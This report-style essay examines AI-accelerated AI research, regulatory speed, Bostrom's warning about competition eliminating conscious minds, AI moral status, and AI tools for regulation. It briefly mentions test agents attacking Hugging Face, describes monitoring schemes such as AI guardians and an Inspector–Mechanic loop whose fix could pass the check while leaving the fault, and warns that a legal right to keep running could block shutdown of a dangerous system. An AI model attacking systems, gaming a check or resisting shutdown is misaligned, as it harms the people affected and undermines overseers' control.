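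There are several reasons to treat the doubling with caution. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and that adding other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of METR's judgment on trust.

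Staff who used the most capable internal model reported a much larger gain, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight because they came from informal Slack polls. But if the staff are even partly right, most of their individual gains don't speed up the company's overall progress. People also still direct the research, with AI mainly assisting them.

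If the pace of AI progress doubles, the doubling time might fall from four months to two and stay there, which would be a large one-time change. Or it might keep falling, as in the toy case. The speed of progress alone is not enough to tell which is happening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the threshold mathematically, finds that a self-amplifying process can begin before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can occur without such a process. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, a new kind of product. An advance like that can speed up progress for a while without making the next advance any easier.

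Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. They assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, and used Epoch's data to estimate how strongly efficiency affects capability. On these assumptions, each extra point on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's researchers at least 15% more productive.

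The observed figure was lower, at about 9% a point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by the end of that period. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

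That conclusion could change quickly. The Indian Express reports that the 12-fold productivity gain is double what staff reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If the increase were real and the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher on the index, the loop would already be past the 15% threshold. The main reason to doubt this is that self-reports are so unreliable.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of less than two. Naam expects diminishing returns, with each step requiring more money and computing power than the last. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive. Naam also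 argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's later access to unreleased models weakened that argument, at least for one company.

Naam presents newer evidence that is harder to dismiss in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts based on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google about real work. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released comparable figures. Both findings may be right, because METR's doubling concerns well-specified tasks at Anthropic and Naam's slow growth concerns messy tasks elsewhere. AI may be improving very quickly at work that a computer can mark and much more slowly at other work.

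This matters because AI research contains both kinds of work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion also quotes, thinks it resembles mathematics, where models recently went from unreliable addition to solving famous problems through persistence and great skill. If he is right, the slow part of research will soon be fast too. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, predicts instead that waste and repetition will increase as developers put more agents on a problem, so that progress will look closer to a straight line in retrospect.

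There is therefore strong evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but weak evidence that each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. The pessimistic argument goes beyond the ordinary pacing problem only if this acceleration continues for at least several rounds of improvement.

### Chips, power and experiments

How much AI research can accelerate depends on the parts that greater intelligence alone cannot speed up. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research overall would go at most ten times faster.

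Experiments are a larger obstacle, because researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experimental work. An automated researcher with too few chips would have to wait to run its experiments, however capable it was. It might choose them better than a person would, but nobody knows how much better.

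The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. In the toy case, capability grows a thousandfold in about 18 months, while computing power would grow only about sixfold at that rate. Nearly all the rest of the gain would have to come from better algorithms. Many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly in very large training runs, so they may not work as well when computing power is scarce.

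Some gains also run out by themselves. Suppose training requires two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI eliminates the computing power needed for one of them. The total falls by half and can fall no further until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows because the remaining work is the kind AI does badly.

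AI companies' access to power and land depends on decisions made outside the industry. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Higher revenue lets AI companies buy more chips and electricity, which creates another feedback loop, but this loop is slower than the one through software because it requires construction.

No one knows when any of these limits will take effect. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion and changed its view several times as it received more information. Two of the economics paper's writers say in a July note published by METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Physical limits will eventually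 stop growth, but regulators cannot count on that happening within the next two years.

### How short can a human decision be?

How quickly people can deliberate depends on what they are deciding. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months, while the Fable 5 order came three days after the model's release. A democracy probably cannot write a good statute in three days, but its officials can issue an order to stop.

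In the toy case, ordinary rulemaking falls behind after a handful of doublings. A three-day emergency order falls behind only from the eighteenth doubling, by which point capability has already grown about 131,000-fold without meeting a bottleneck. The claim that AI will outrun *any* human process is therefore far more speculative than the claim that it will outrun ordinary rulemaking.

An emergency order is useful only if officials know they need it. In a second publication from November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this assessment on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. In the toy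 case, the first doubling would be nearly complete after 113 days, and later in the series several doublings would fit into the same period.

METR says Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, an earlier review by METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. Among other faults, the report relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. Officials relying on the company's public documents would have had late and overly reassuring information.

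In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't justify withholding it from a regulator bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A standing right of access would be faster than a subpoena and wouldn't require someone to be worried first.

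### From capability to harm

Rapid progress in AI research does not harm people until the results are used outside the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build on them, and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. In high-stakes fields such as medicine, safety requirements slow adoption further. On this view, regulators have time because they are dealing with the spread of products through society rather than the latest research result.

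Evidence from ordinary business gives this view good support. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They also think acceleration is more likely to be narrow in the near term. AI could become far better at mathematics and at improving algorithms while changing slowly in messier areas of life. An agency responsible for recruitment software or medical devices could probably cope with that.

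But some harms can occur without anyone adopting AI. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and no customer had bought them. Anyone who steals a model's weights gains its abilities at once. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a company or government far ahead of its rivals could suddenly gain power over them, and that political elites could use a brief advantage to capture institutions. Such a capture would be effectively irreversible, because it would remove the people who could correct it.

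Narayanan and Kapoor reply that attackers also face real-world obstacles, and that defenders can use the same AI to find and fix weaknesses. This is a reasonable answer if hacking improves gradually. It is less convincing if one developer has a model several doublings ahead of anything the defenders can use, because the defence then depends on that developer sharing the model in time. The premise about irreversible harm therefore applies to a small class of dangers, and slow adoption protects against most of the rest.

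### Rules written in advance

Regulators have to write rules for this small class of dangers before seeing them, so the argument depends on whether advance rules can work. Rules that describe products become outdated, as the AI Act's treatment of agents showed. Regulators can instead write rules about what developers need to build a model, such as the chips and data centres that Miotti thinks governments could already control. These inputs change slowly even when models' abilities change fast, and officials can count them before training begins, without predicting what the model will be able to do.

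Control over the inputs to AI weakens with time. The economist Robin Hanson estimates on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. If the cost of building a system fell at the same rate, a system that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in three years. Hanson concludes that to keep control over AI of a given power, a regulator would have to cover ever more firms, countries and kinds of hardware, and would in effect need a world government. He also points out that people mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them, so a rule that prevents powerful AI also delays learning to control it.

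His objection is strong against any plan to contain a particular capability permanently, but weaker against a rule that covers only the largest training runs at any given time. If a dangerous new ability first appears in a model that needs an enormous data centre, officials who monitor such data centres have a chance to find it before smaller developers can reproduce it.

The time this gains depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates ranging from about threefold to tenfold a year for recent growth in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a new ability requires 100 times as much computing power as an ordinary firm can afford, and the firm's computing power stays the same. The ability would come within the firm's reach in a little over four years at threefold growth, and in two years at tenfold growth. Two years is also the length of the rulemaking in the toy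 case. If AI research then doubled its pace, the two years would shrink to about one.

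## What is Bostrom's warning about a society without morally significant minds?

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that unchecked competition could gradually eliminate every morally significant mind, meaning every being whose welfare matters for its own sake, while the economy kept growing and technology kept improving. The resulting society would be rich and highly intelligent, but nobody would be there to benefit. Most of the harms that worry AI regulators involve an event that somebody could notice and perhaps stop, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model, but this harm could build up without such an event.

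Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep producing better things because it has done so in the past. By evolution he means cultural and technological change as well as biological change. Life began with unconscious replicators and led to creatures with minds, and in the past few centuries people have become much richer and longer-lived. But observers would see an encouraging record like this even if success were extremely rare. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone able to wonder about the odds would still live on one of the exceptions. Even if the trend was no accident, it could stop when the conditions behind it change, and most of Bostrom's paper is about this possibility.

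### The Mindless Outsourcers

One of his two scenarios starts with mind uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a brain in fine detail and run the result as a program. Some people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers later learn to isolate modules of an uploaded mind, such as those for language or arithmetic, and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard cooperate more easily and earn more, so the standard spreads.

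In Bostrom's scenario, an upload can rent arithmetic when it does its accounts instead of keeping the ability itself. It can hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and later an executive module to study its goals and manage its affairs. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, as some people like to grow their own vegetables, but the others are more efficient and eventually outcompete them. The surviving economy might consist of single modules, or of enormous colonies of modules, with nothing in between that resembles a person.

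Bostrom judges whether this would be a loss by looking at how people value comparable things today. A multinational company is complex and contains people, but hardly anyone thinks it has feelings of its own beyond theirs, and its owners can dissolve it without wronging it. A surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain does not wrong that part either. If everything in the future economy were like a company or a piece of brain, that economy's wealth would be worth nothing to anyone.

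The scenario might not happen if minds work less efficiently when split into separate parts. An arithmetic module may work well only with a language module made to match it, and both may need a matching executive module. The most efficient unit would then be roughly the size of a human mind, and the trade in parts would never develop. Bostrom mentions that economists ask a similar question about firms, which do some work themselves and buy the rest, but he doesn't try to settle the matter. He claims only that nobody has a compelling reason to be confident that mind-sized units are the most efficient. Human-like minds may be the best design for a brain made of neurons but a poor one for a computer that can copy modules at will.

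Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so a society of conscious machines could matter as much as a human one. The catastrophe would be a society with no conscious beings left, biological or artificial.

### All-Work-And-No-Fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, minds remain conscious but their lives lose most of what makes them worth living. People enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship for their own sake because these inclinations helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but the inclinations may not help in future. The most successful worker might be one who toils without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This could happen without anyone taking minds apart, and even if consciousness turned out to be useful.

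Bostrom returned to both ideas in *Superintelligence*, in a chapter on multipolar outcomes, where no single power takes control of the world. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, lists several ways the lives of artificial workers could go badly. Copying would be cheap, so an employer might create a copy of a mind for one task and switch it off afterwards. Selection would favour minds that like to work, and they would be free of injury, but it is unclear whether happiness would make them work harder. In the long run, artificial minds might have no experiences at all if having them were not the most effective way to earn wages. Bostrom compares this extreme case to "a Disneyland with no children", full of marvels that nobody is there to enjoy.

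### Why competition could turn against minds

People today spend much effort on things that do not help them reproduce. Bostrom attributes this to human nature being in evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that evolution shaped people's desires for conditions that no longer exist. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm as often as he could. Few men do, because most people have no strong wish for descendants in the abstract. Couples in rich countries also typically have far fewer children than they could support.

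This mismatch helps explain why people are comfortable. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for about two centuries, partly because people want few children and have them slowly. If conditions stayed the same for long enough, selection would favour people who want more children. The Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control, already average nine children per woman, according to figures Bostrom cites.

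An upload or an AI could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would need no childhood, so a population of them might double in days or less, and no economy could keep up. Bostrom points out that even if settlers spread through space at the speed of light, the resources within their reach would grow only polynomially, while an unrestrained population grows exponentially. A government that promised every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until minds could barely afford to run, and any activity that didn't help them earn enough to keep running would put them at risk.

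A small disadvantage is enough under such conditions. Suppose two lineages of artificial minds start out equal. The first reinvests everything it earns and grows 10% a period, while the second spends a little on experience for its own sake and grows 9%. After *n* periods, the second lineage's size as a fraction of the first's is

(1.09 ÷ 1.10)ⁿ

The fraction falls to a half after 76 periods, to a tenth after 252 and to a thousandth after about 756. If a period is a year, the fall to a thousandth takes longer than most states have existed. But if the first lineage doubles once a day, 756 periods last 104 days, less than half the eight months the EU needed to pass its Digital Omnibus.

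The result depends on how much experience slows growth. If it lowers growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, from 10% to 9.9%, the fall to a thousandth takes about 7,600 periods. If it doesn't slow growth at all, the fall never happens. The calculation also assumes that the gap in growth rates stays the same. The second lineage could instead devote fewer resources to experience once it saw that it was falling behind, but its conscious minds would then survive by giving up the experiences that made them worth preserving.

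The second lineage need not shrink in absolute terms as long as resources keep growing. Bostrom therefore distinguishes between losing what one has and getting a shrinking share of a growing total. He considers even a shrinking share a disaster, because the faster lineage would take space, sunlight and matter that conscious beings could have used for something better. Once there is nothing left to expand into, a shrinking share also means fewer resources.

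### Could play survive as a signal?

Traits that look useless often have a use. Only a healthy peacock can maintain an extravagant tail, so the tail is a sign of health that is hard to fake. Human music, jokes and dancing may advertise fitness or intelligence in a similar way. If future minds also needed to impress one another, playfulness and perhaps consciousness could survive because they use up resources, which makes them hard to fake.

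Bostrom cannot rule this out, but he doubts it offers much security. Many natural displays serve sexual selection, and uploads could reproduce without sex. There may also be less wasteful ways to prove one's qualities. Lenders already rely on bank statements more than on a borrower's expensive watch, and an auditor could one day inspect a mind directly and certify what it can do. Some costly signals also have no value in themselves. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth. Future minds might need to show off in ways that nobody enjoys.

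### A singleton that changes what survives

If competition leads this way by default, society could try to keep the dangerous types of mind from arising, or it could change the conditions under which minds compete. Bostrom argues that prevention alone would not be enough. Error-correcting codes could eliminate copying mistakes, but new types of mind also appear when existing ones learn, grow or exchange modules, and nobody can predict all the results. Preventing all new types might require a completely static society. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. A narrower law, such as one against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values, could still be useful.

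He therefore wants to change selection so that it favours what he calls eudaemonic agents, the conscious minds that still do things for their own sake. A ban on outsourcing would be wasteful because outsourcing is often the most efficient option. A tax on it, combined with a subsidy for eudaemonic minds, would limit it to the tasks where it brings the largest gains. Mindless agents could still exist, and property-owning robots that feel nothing might even leave conscious beings better off if they added more to the economy than they took from it.

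Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that the market alone would preserve conscious life, even though anyone who values art and leisure can pay for them. Productive but mindless agents could rob conscious people, or influence governments to write laws in the agents' favour. The values of the conscious population could drift over the generations. Even if millions of people wanted conscious life to continue, each might leave others to pay for it, because one person's contribution would make almost no difference.

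The tax works only if everyone pays it. Suppose a government taxes the faster of the two lineages so that its growth falls from 10% to 9.5%, and spends the money on raising the other's growth from 9% to 9.5%. If a third lineage lives abroad and grows 10% untaxed, each of the first two will be a thousandth of the third's size after about 1,500 periods. Protecting a lineage within one country shifts the competition to one between countries. A government that foresaw this might drop its protections long before it lost any ground.

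Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that people everywhere share and enforce. It might interfere little in daily life as long as it could protect its own basic rules. Bostrom thinks some conscious minds might instead survive a general war by joining the winning side in an alliance that nobody could later leave. But that alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, reached by a much more dangerous route.

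Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton would also be dangerous, because an oppressive one could be global and permanent. With no rival power left, there might be nobody to correct it. His remedy therefore trades one risk of irreversible harm for another. He treats the question of which policies make sense now as separate.

### How likely is an empty society?

Bostrom presents this outcome as possible but does not predict it. He says there is no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption that evolution leads to these outcomes by default, and the case for a singleton applies only if it does. Everything valuable would disappear only if competition stayed intense and decentralised for a long time, conscious experience put those who have it at a disadvantage, and every attempt to protect it failed.

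Consciousness may well be useful enough to justify the resources it uses. Awareness of one's own thinking helps a person explain it to others and correct for misleading impressions, and a machine in a hostile environment might need something similar to notice an intruder manipulating it. Consciousness might even be inseparable from intelligence, so that any system able to learn and plan as flexibly as a person would have experiences. Selection for intelligence would then preserve conscious minds without help from regulators.

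But consciousness being useful in a brain doesn't show that every useful system needs it. A company can monitor its own accounts, presumably without feeling anything. Engineers might find an equally efficient way for an AI to monitor itself without consciousness, and a narrow module might need little self-monitoring. Even if consciousness is inseparable from intelligence, conscious minds could still have miserable or monotonous lives.

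Competition may also be weaker than Bostrom's scenarios require. People who own capital can live on the returns even if they aren't the most efficient workers. *Superintelligence* imagines biological humans scraping by on meagre savings, but *Superintelligence 18* considers this fairly unlikely. It expects people to do well if they have some investments, keep most of their property safe from theft and trickery, and do not multiply too fast. This reply assumes that the legal system will keep protecting owners from much more capable agents that want their property, and Bostrom doubts that it will.

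Conscious minds could also copy their rivals' strategy. The second lineage could reinvest everything, grow at 10% like the first, and postpone its enjoyment until it had no room left to expand. This works only if the lineage still wants enjoyment after hundreds of periods without it, and if being conscious does not slow its growth.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines such built-in disadvantages in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). He worries that values such as beauty, consciousness and the prevention of suffering may lose to "locust-like" ones that seek growth and power for their own sake, even if researchers solve the technical problem of alignment. In the online discussion of the talk, one commenter guessed that leaving the locusts completely unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, but still wanted serious precautions in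 case attackers in space turned out to have an advantage over defenders.

Many people who work on alignment would put it ahead of questions about machine consciousness. Aligned AI systems would try to preserve whatever people find valuable, even if they felt nothing, whereas conscious AI with hostile goals would have no obvious reason to create happy successors. This argument is convincing if the systems serve humanity as a whole. But an AI that faithfully serves one company will help it compete, and under enough pressure this could include replacing conscious workers with cheaper systems that feel nothing.

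Governments could cooperate more easily if a capacity for enjoyment uses only a tiny part of the computing power that an intelligent mind needs, because a rule requiring that capacity would then be easy to obey and few would bother to evade it. Authorities might not have to catch every violation immediately. In the original example, a mindless lineage that starts as one ten-thousandth of the population takes about 505 periods to reach 1%. A government could act at that point and still be in time, but only if it could tell which lineage was mindless.

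Robin Hanson, whom *Superintelligence 18* quotes at length, questions whether the outcome would be as bad as it sounds. Foragers often despised the way farmers lived, and farmers have criticised industrial society. Hanson asks people to consider a strange future from the point of view of its typical residents before rejecting it, since those residents may take pride in their lives and think them well worth living. If so, All-Work-And-No-Fun might be misnamed. His argument does not apply to the Mindless Outsourcers, because their society would have no residents with a point of view to consider.

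The complete disappearance of consciousness seems the less likely of Bostrom's two scenarios, because consciousness would have to make minds less efficient and be separable from everything useful they do. The other scenario, a future of conscious drudgery, requires only intense competition and workers who earn more by giving up everything in life except work.

### What different theories of consciousness imply

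The danger also depends on what makes a system conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system processes information, whatever the system is made of. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) take this view in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, although they describe their propositions as very tentative. They think that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that some AI systems with quite different designs could be too. They do not find it obvious whether present or near-term AI is conscious to any degree.

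They expect the truth to lie somewhere near a few existing functionalist theories. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when a system makes it available to many specialised processes at once. If this is right, a language module running alone would probably feel nothing, but a group of modules that constantly shared information might be conscious together. The effect of outsourcing would then depend on how the modules communicate, and a government could in principle subsidise designs that support experience. If higher-order theories are right instead, a mental state is conscious when the system has a thought about that state, and the government would favour different designs.

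Others believe that consciousness depends on the biology of living brains. Bostrom and Shulman list the philosopher John Searle's work among the views they reject. Searle argues that running the right program is not enough to produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer makes nothing wet. If experience requires living tissue, an upload would never be conscious, however convincingly it described its feelings. Minds would disappear when people uploaded themselves or machines replaced them, even if competition stripped nothing away. A society without conscious minds would arrive much sooner, and taxes on outsourcing between uploads would come too late to prevent it.

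According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure. A system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, in ways the separate parts cannot account for. Two machines with different circuits could therefore run the same program and behave identically but differ in consciousness. Supporters of the theory generally think that conventional digital computers have very little consciousness, even when they simulate a brain. If they are right, a society of uploads running on ordinary chips would have almost no consciousness, but new hardware might make the uploads conscious without changing their observable behavior.

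Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated information theory because it allows a system to have almost any amount of consciousness, whatever its psychological abilities. They think a good theory should help explain why people have a concept of consciousness and talk about it. This is a serious objection for anyone who starts from what minds do, but supporters of the theory start from what experience is like and are unlikely to accept it. Until the dispute is settled, the same data centre could be counted as containing many conscious minds or none.

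### Two errors about moral status

Companies are already building AI systems, so regulators cannot wait for philosophers to agree on which ones have welfare. There is no accepted test. Conversation is weak evidence, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, and developers can train a model to claim or deny feelings. Lawmakers may therefore protect systems that have no welfare or neglect systems that can suffer.

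Protecting systems that have no welfare could do serious harm. Companies can design software to be charming and sympathetic, and the public may come to see any restriction on it as cruel. If the law then gave such systems a right to keep running, officials might be unable to switch off a dangerous one. Political rights would be riskier still. Bostrom and Shulman point out that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. These laws could even speed up the outcome Bostrom fears, by transferring money and power from beings with welfare to systems without it.

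Neglecting real minds could cause suffering on an enormous scale, and Bostrom and Shulman compare the danger to factory farming. They hold that two runs of the same conscious program contain twice as much experience as one, and that a faster mind has proportionally more subjective time. On these assumptions, a million copies running at ten times human speed would live through ten million subjective years in one calendar year. If they were miserable, a regulator who took two years to investigate would allow twenty million years of misery.

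A mind's consent would not be enough to show that its treatment was acceptable. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a developer could engineer consent, or that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a vast exploited workforce because employers wanted compliance. They advise against making minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist. A welfare inspector who relied on interviews could be misled by a suffering mind designed to say it was content.

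Some precautions make sense whichever error is more likely. Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing copies of early AI systems, so that a later society which understands them better can compensate any that deserved it. Storage costs little, and it lets officials restrict or shut down a system now without permanently denying it fair treatment. A rule against making systems that appear to suffer for entertainment would do little harm if the systems turned out to feel nothing. These measures reduce the harm from a mistake, but they don't help a regulator decide whether to subsidise a system as a mind or tax it as a machine, as Bostrom's remedy requires.

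### Rules that would have to restrain competition

Regulators usually look for a product that causes harm or a person who breaks a rule, and Bostrom's scenarios might contain neither. An uploaded mind that rents an arithmetic module harms nobody, and neither does the company that supplies it. Each transaction could pass a safety review and benefit both parties, while millions of them together eliminated the beings the safety rules were meant to protect. A regulator would have to restrain the competition itself by changing which kinds of mind and organisation it rewards.

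Obedience to safety rules would not show that anyone benefits, either. An AI system can be secure, honest and properly supervised without having any welfare of its own, and an economy made up only of such systems could have an excellent compliance record. Regulators mostly assume that goods and services eventually reach people. In Bostrom's extreme case that assumption is false, and regulators could not detect this from the usual measures, such as output, accident rates or the number of violations.

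Early signs of the danger would also be hard to act on, because detecting them would require a test of welfare that doesn't exist, so protection would need to be in place beforehand. Bostrom and Shulman add that unregulated evolution would override the values of existing governments and electorates in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run. If the takeoff were fast, voters might have no chance to object.

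Limits on copying are probably the most practical first step, because they address the population growth that makes competition so severe. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once minds can copy themselves cheaply, a universal basic income could not last long without such limits. A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion suggested treating a mind and all its copies as a single "citizen unit" that shares a fixed number of votes and one basic income. Anyone could make more copies, but the unit would have to support them from its own resources and would gain no votes.

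Other participants quickly found problems with this. Copies grow apart over time, and one of them may eventually deserve to leave and count as a separate person. If the unit can delete its members, the law must decide how to protect them from abuse. And someone has to stop efficient units from taking over the others' resources, which again requires an authority strong enough to enforce its rules on everyone.

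A limit on copying still has one advantage over a subsidy for conscious minds, because inspectors could enforce it by counting running copies and the computers that hold them, without knowing whether the copies feel anything.

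## Which parts of oversight could regulators hand to AI?

A regulator could use a machine to count the running copies of a program, which is routine work, but deciding how many copies the law should allow is a political choice. Most of a regulator's work falls between the two and involves some judgement. Proposals to use AI in regulation differ mainly in how much of that judgement they would transfer from people to AI.

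| What the AI does | What people still decide | Gap it mainly narrows | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assists officials | Every rule and every case | Understanding gap and part of the rule gap | In use |
| Enforces rules that people wrote | The rules and the hard cases | Reaction gap | In use for narrow tasks, proposed for AI agents |
| Adjusts rules towards a goal that people set | The goal and the limits on adjustment | Rule gap | Mostly proposed |
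| Designs the rules | At most the broad aim | Rule gap and reaction gap | Proposed only |

### AI that assists officials

Agencies have used AI as an assistant for years. *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (Cuéllar and Huq, 2022) draws on a 2020 report that found more than 150 predictive tools in 63 US civilian agencies. Officials used them to find facts, help write rules, choose whom to investigate and detect violations.

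Generative AI has since extended this to reading and drafting. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an assistant named Elsa that summarises and compares documents. CNN reported the next month that employees had caught it inventing studies. That summer, The Washington Post reported that the US housing department had used an AI tool to review more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks, looking for rules to repeal. An employee said the tool had misread some of the law. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. These tools save time, but officials still have to check the output, and nobody has published a good measure of the net saving.

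AI could save regulators a lot of time. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an official estimate that the average US environmental impact statement took 1,675 days, and much of that work is gathering and summarising evidence. But AI speeds up only the steps it is used for. If research and drafting take six months of a 24-month rulemaking, AI that did both instantly would still leave 18 months of consultation, political decisions and legal review.

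An AI meant to assist officials can also end up making the decisions. An official who has to approve 300 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. The official may have the legal authority to decide, but at that pace will usually accept the AI's recommendation. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) expects regulators to hand over more tasks as AI improves and governance gets harder, and warns that officials may be unable to understand the resulting decisions.

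### AI that enforces rules people wrote

An AI assistant does little to close the reaction gap, because the harm may be over before an official reads its alert. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that supervision after the fact stops working as a way to manage risk once companies rely on autonomous AI. They want regulation to become active, which in practice means something has to check the AI while it runs.

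In 2016, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed "AI guardians", separate programs that watch a working AI system and check that it stays within the law. The Etzionis thought guardians were necessary because a system that keeps learning can drift from its original instructions. For example, a self-driving car that learns from other drivers may learn to speed. Legislators would set the speed limit, the guardian would monitor the car and report or correct violations, and people would remain in charge of the guardian.

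In CACM's *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, the engineer Rahul Chandel proposes building enforcement into the working system. He describes a messaging platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, while each new algorithm waited weeks for legal and compliance review. His software would apply preset rules and correct violations before the harm spreads. One reader objected that the system would then be governing itself. Chandel replied that people would write the rules, that he had routine matters such as fraud detection in mind, and that the software should stop and refer difficult cases to a person. Even if people write the rules, the company would still be running its own enforcer. Chandel says his systems are more reliable than manual review but gives no figures that would let anyone check.

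Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, describe a system that would repair violations as well as find them. It has two parts:

1. An "Inspector" takes in current information about an AI system and compares it with the law. If a set of training data contains too many errors, for instance, the Inspector identifies the data and the provision of the EU's AI Act that it violates.
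2. A "Mechanic" corrects the fault, perhaps by cleaning the data or retraining the model, and sends the system back for another inspection.

The loop repeats until the Inspector finds no violation. Marino and Lane want the repaired system to be ready for use without a person testing it, because waiting for a human test would lose much of the speed. Their paper is a research plan, and some of what it requires does not exist yet. The Inspector would need reliable information about components from outside suppliers, and verifying it without direct access to the components is still an open problem. The loop would also end if the Mechanic made a change that passed the Inspector's check but left the fault in place.

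### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) sets out the most elaborate enforcement scheme. It starts from a weakness in the technical credentials that AI agents now carry. A credential can prove that an agent had permission to enter a computer system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person validly authorised what it did.

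Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture would work as follows:

1. The person or company responsible for an agent enters it in an independent registry.
2. They attach the contracts and mandates that govern the agent. Each has ordinary legal text paired with code that a computer can apply, and it can also refer to the legislation and court decisions in force.
3. Before each act that these documents cover, a software check called the legal interlock compares the act with them. It allows the act, denies it, escalates it to a person or forwards the decision to another designated system.
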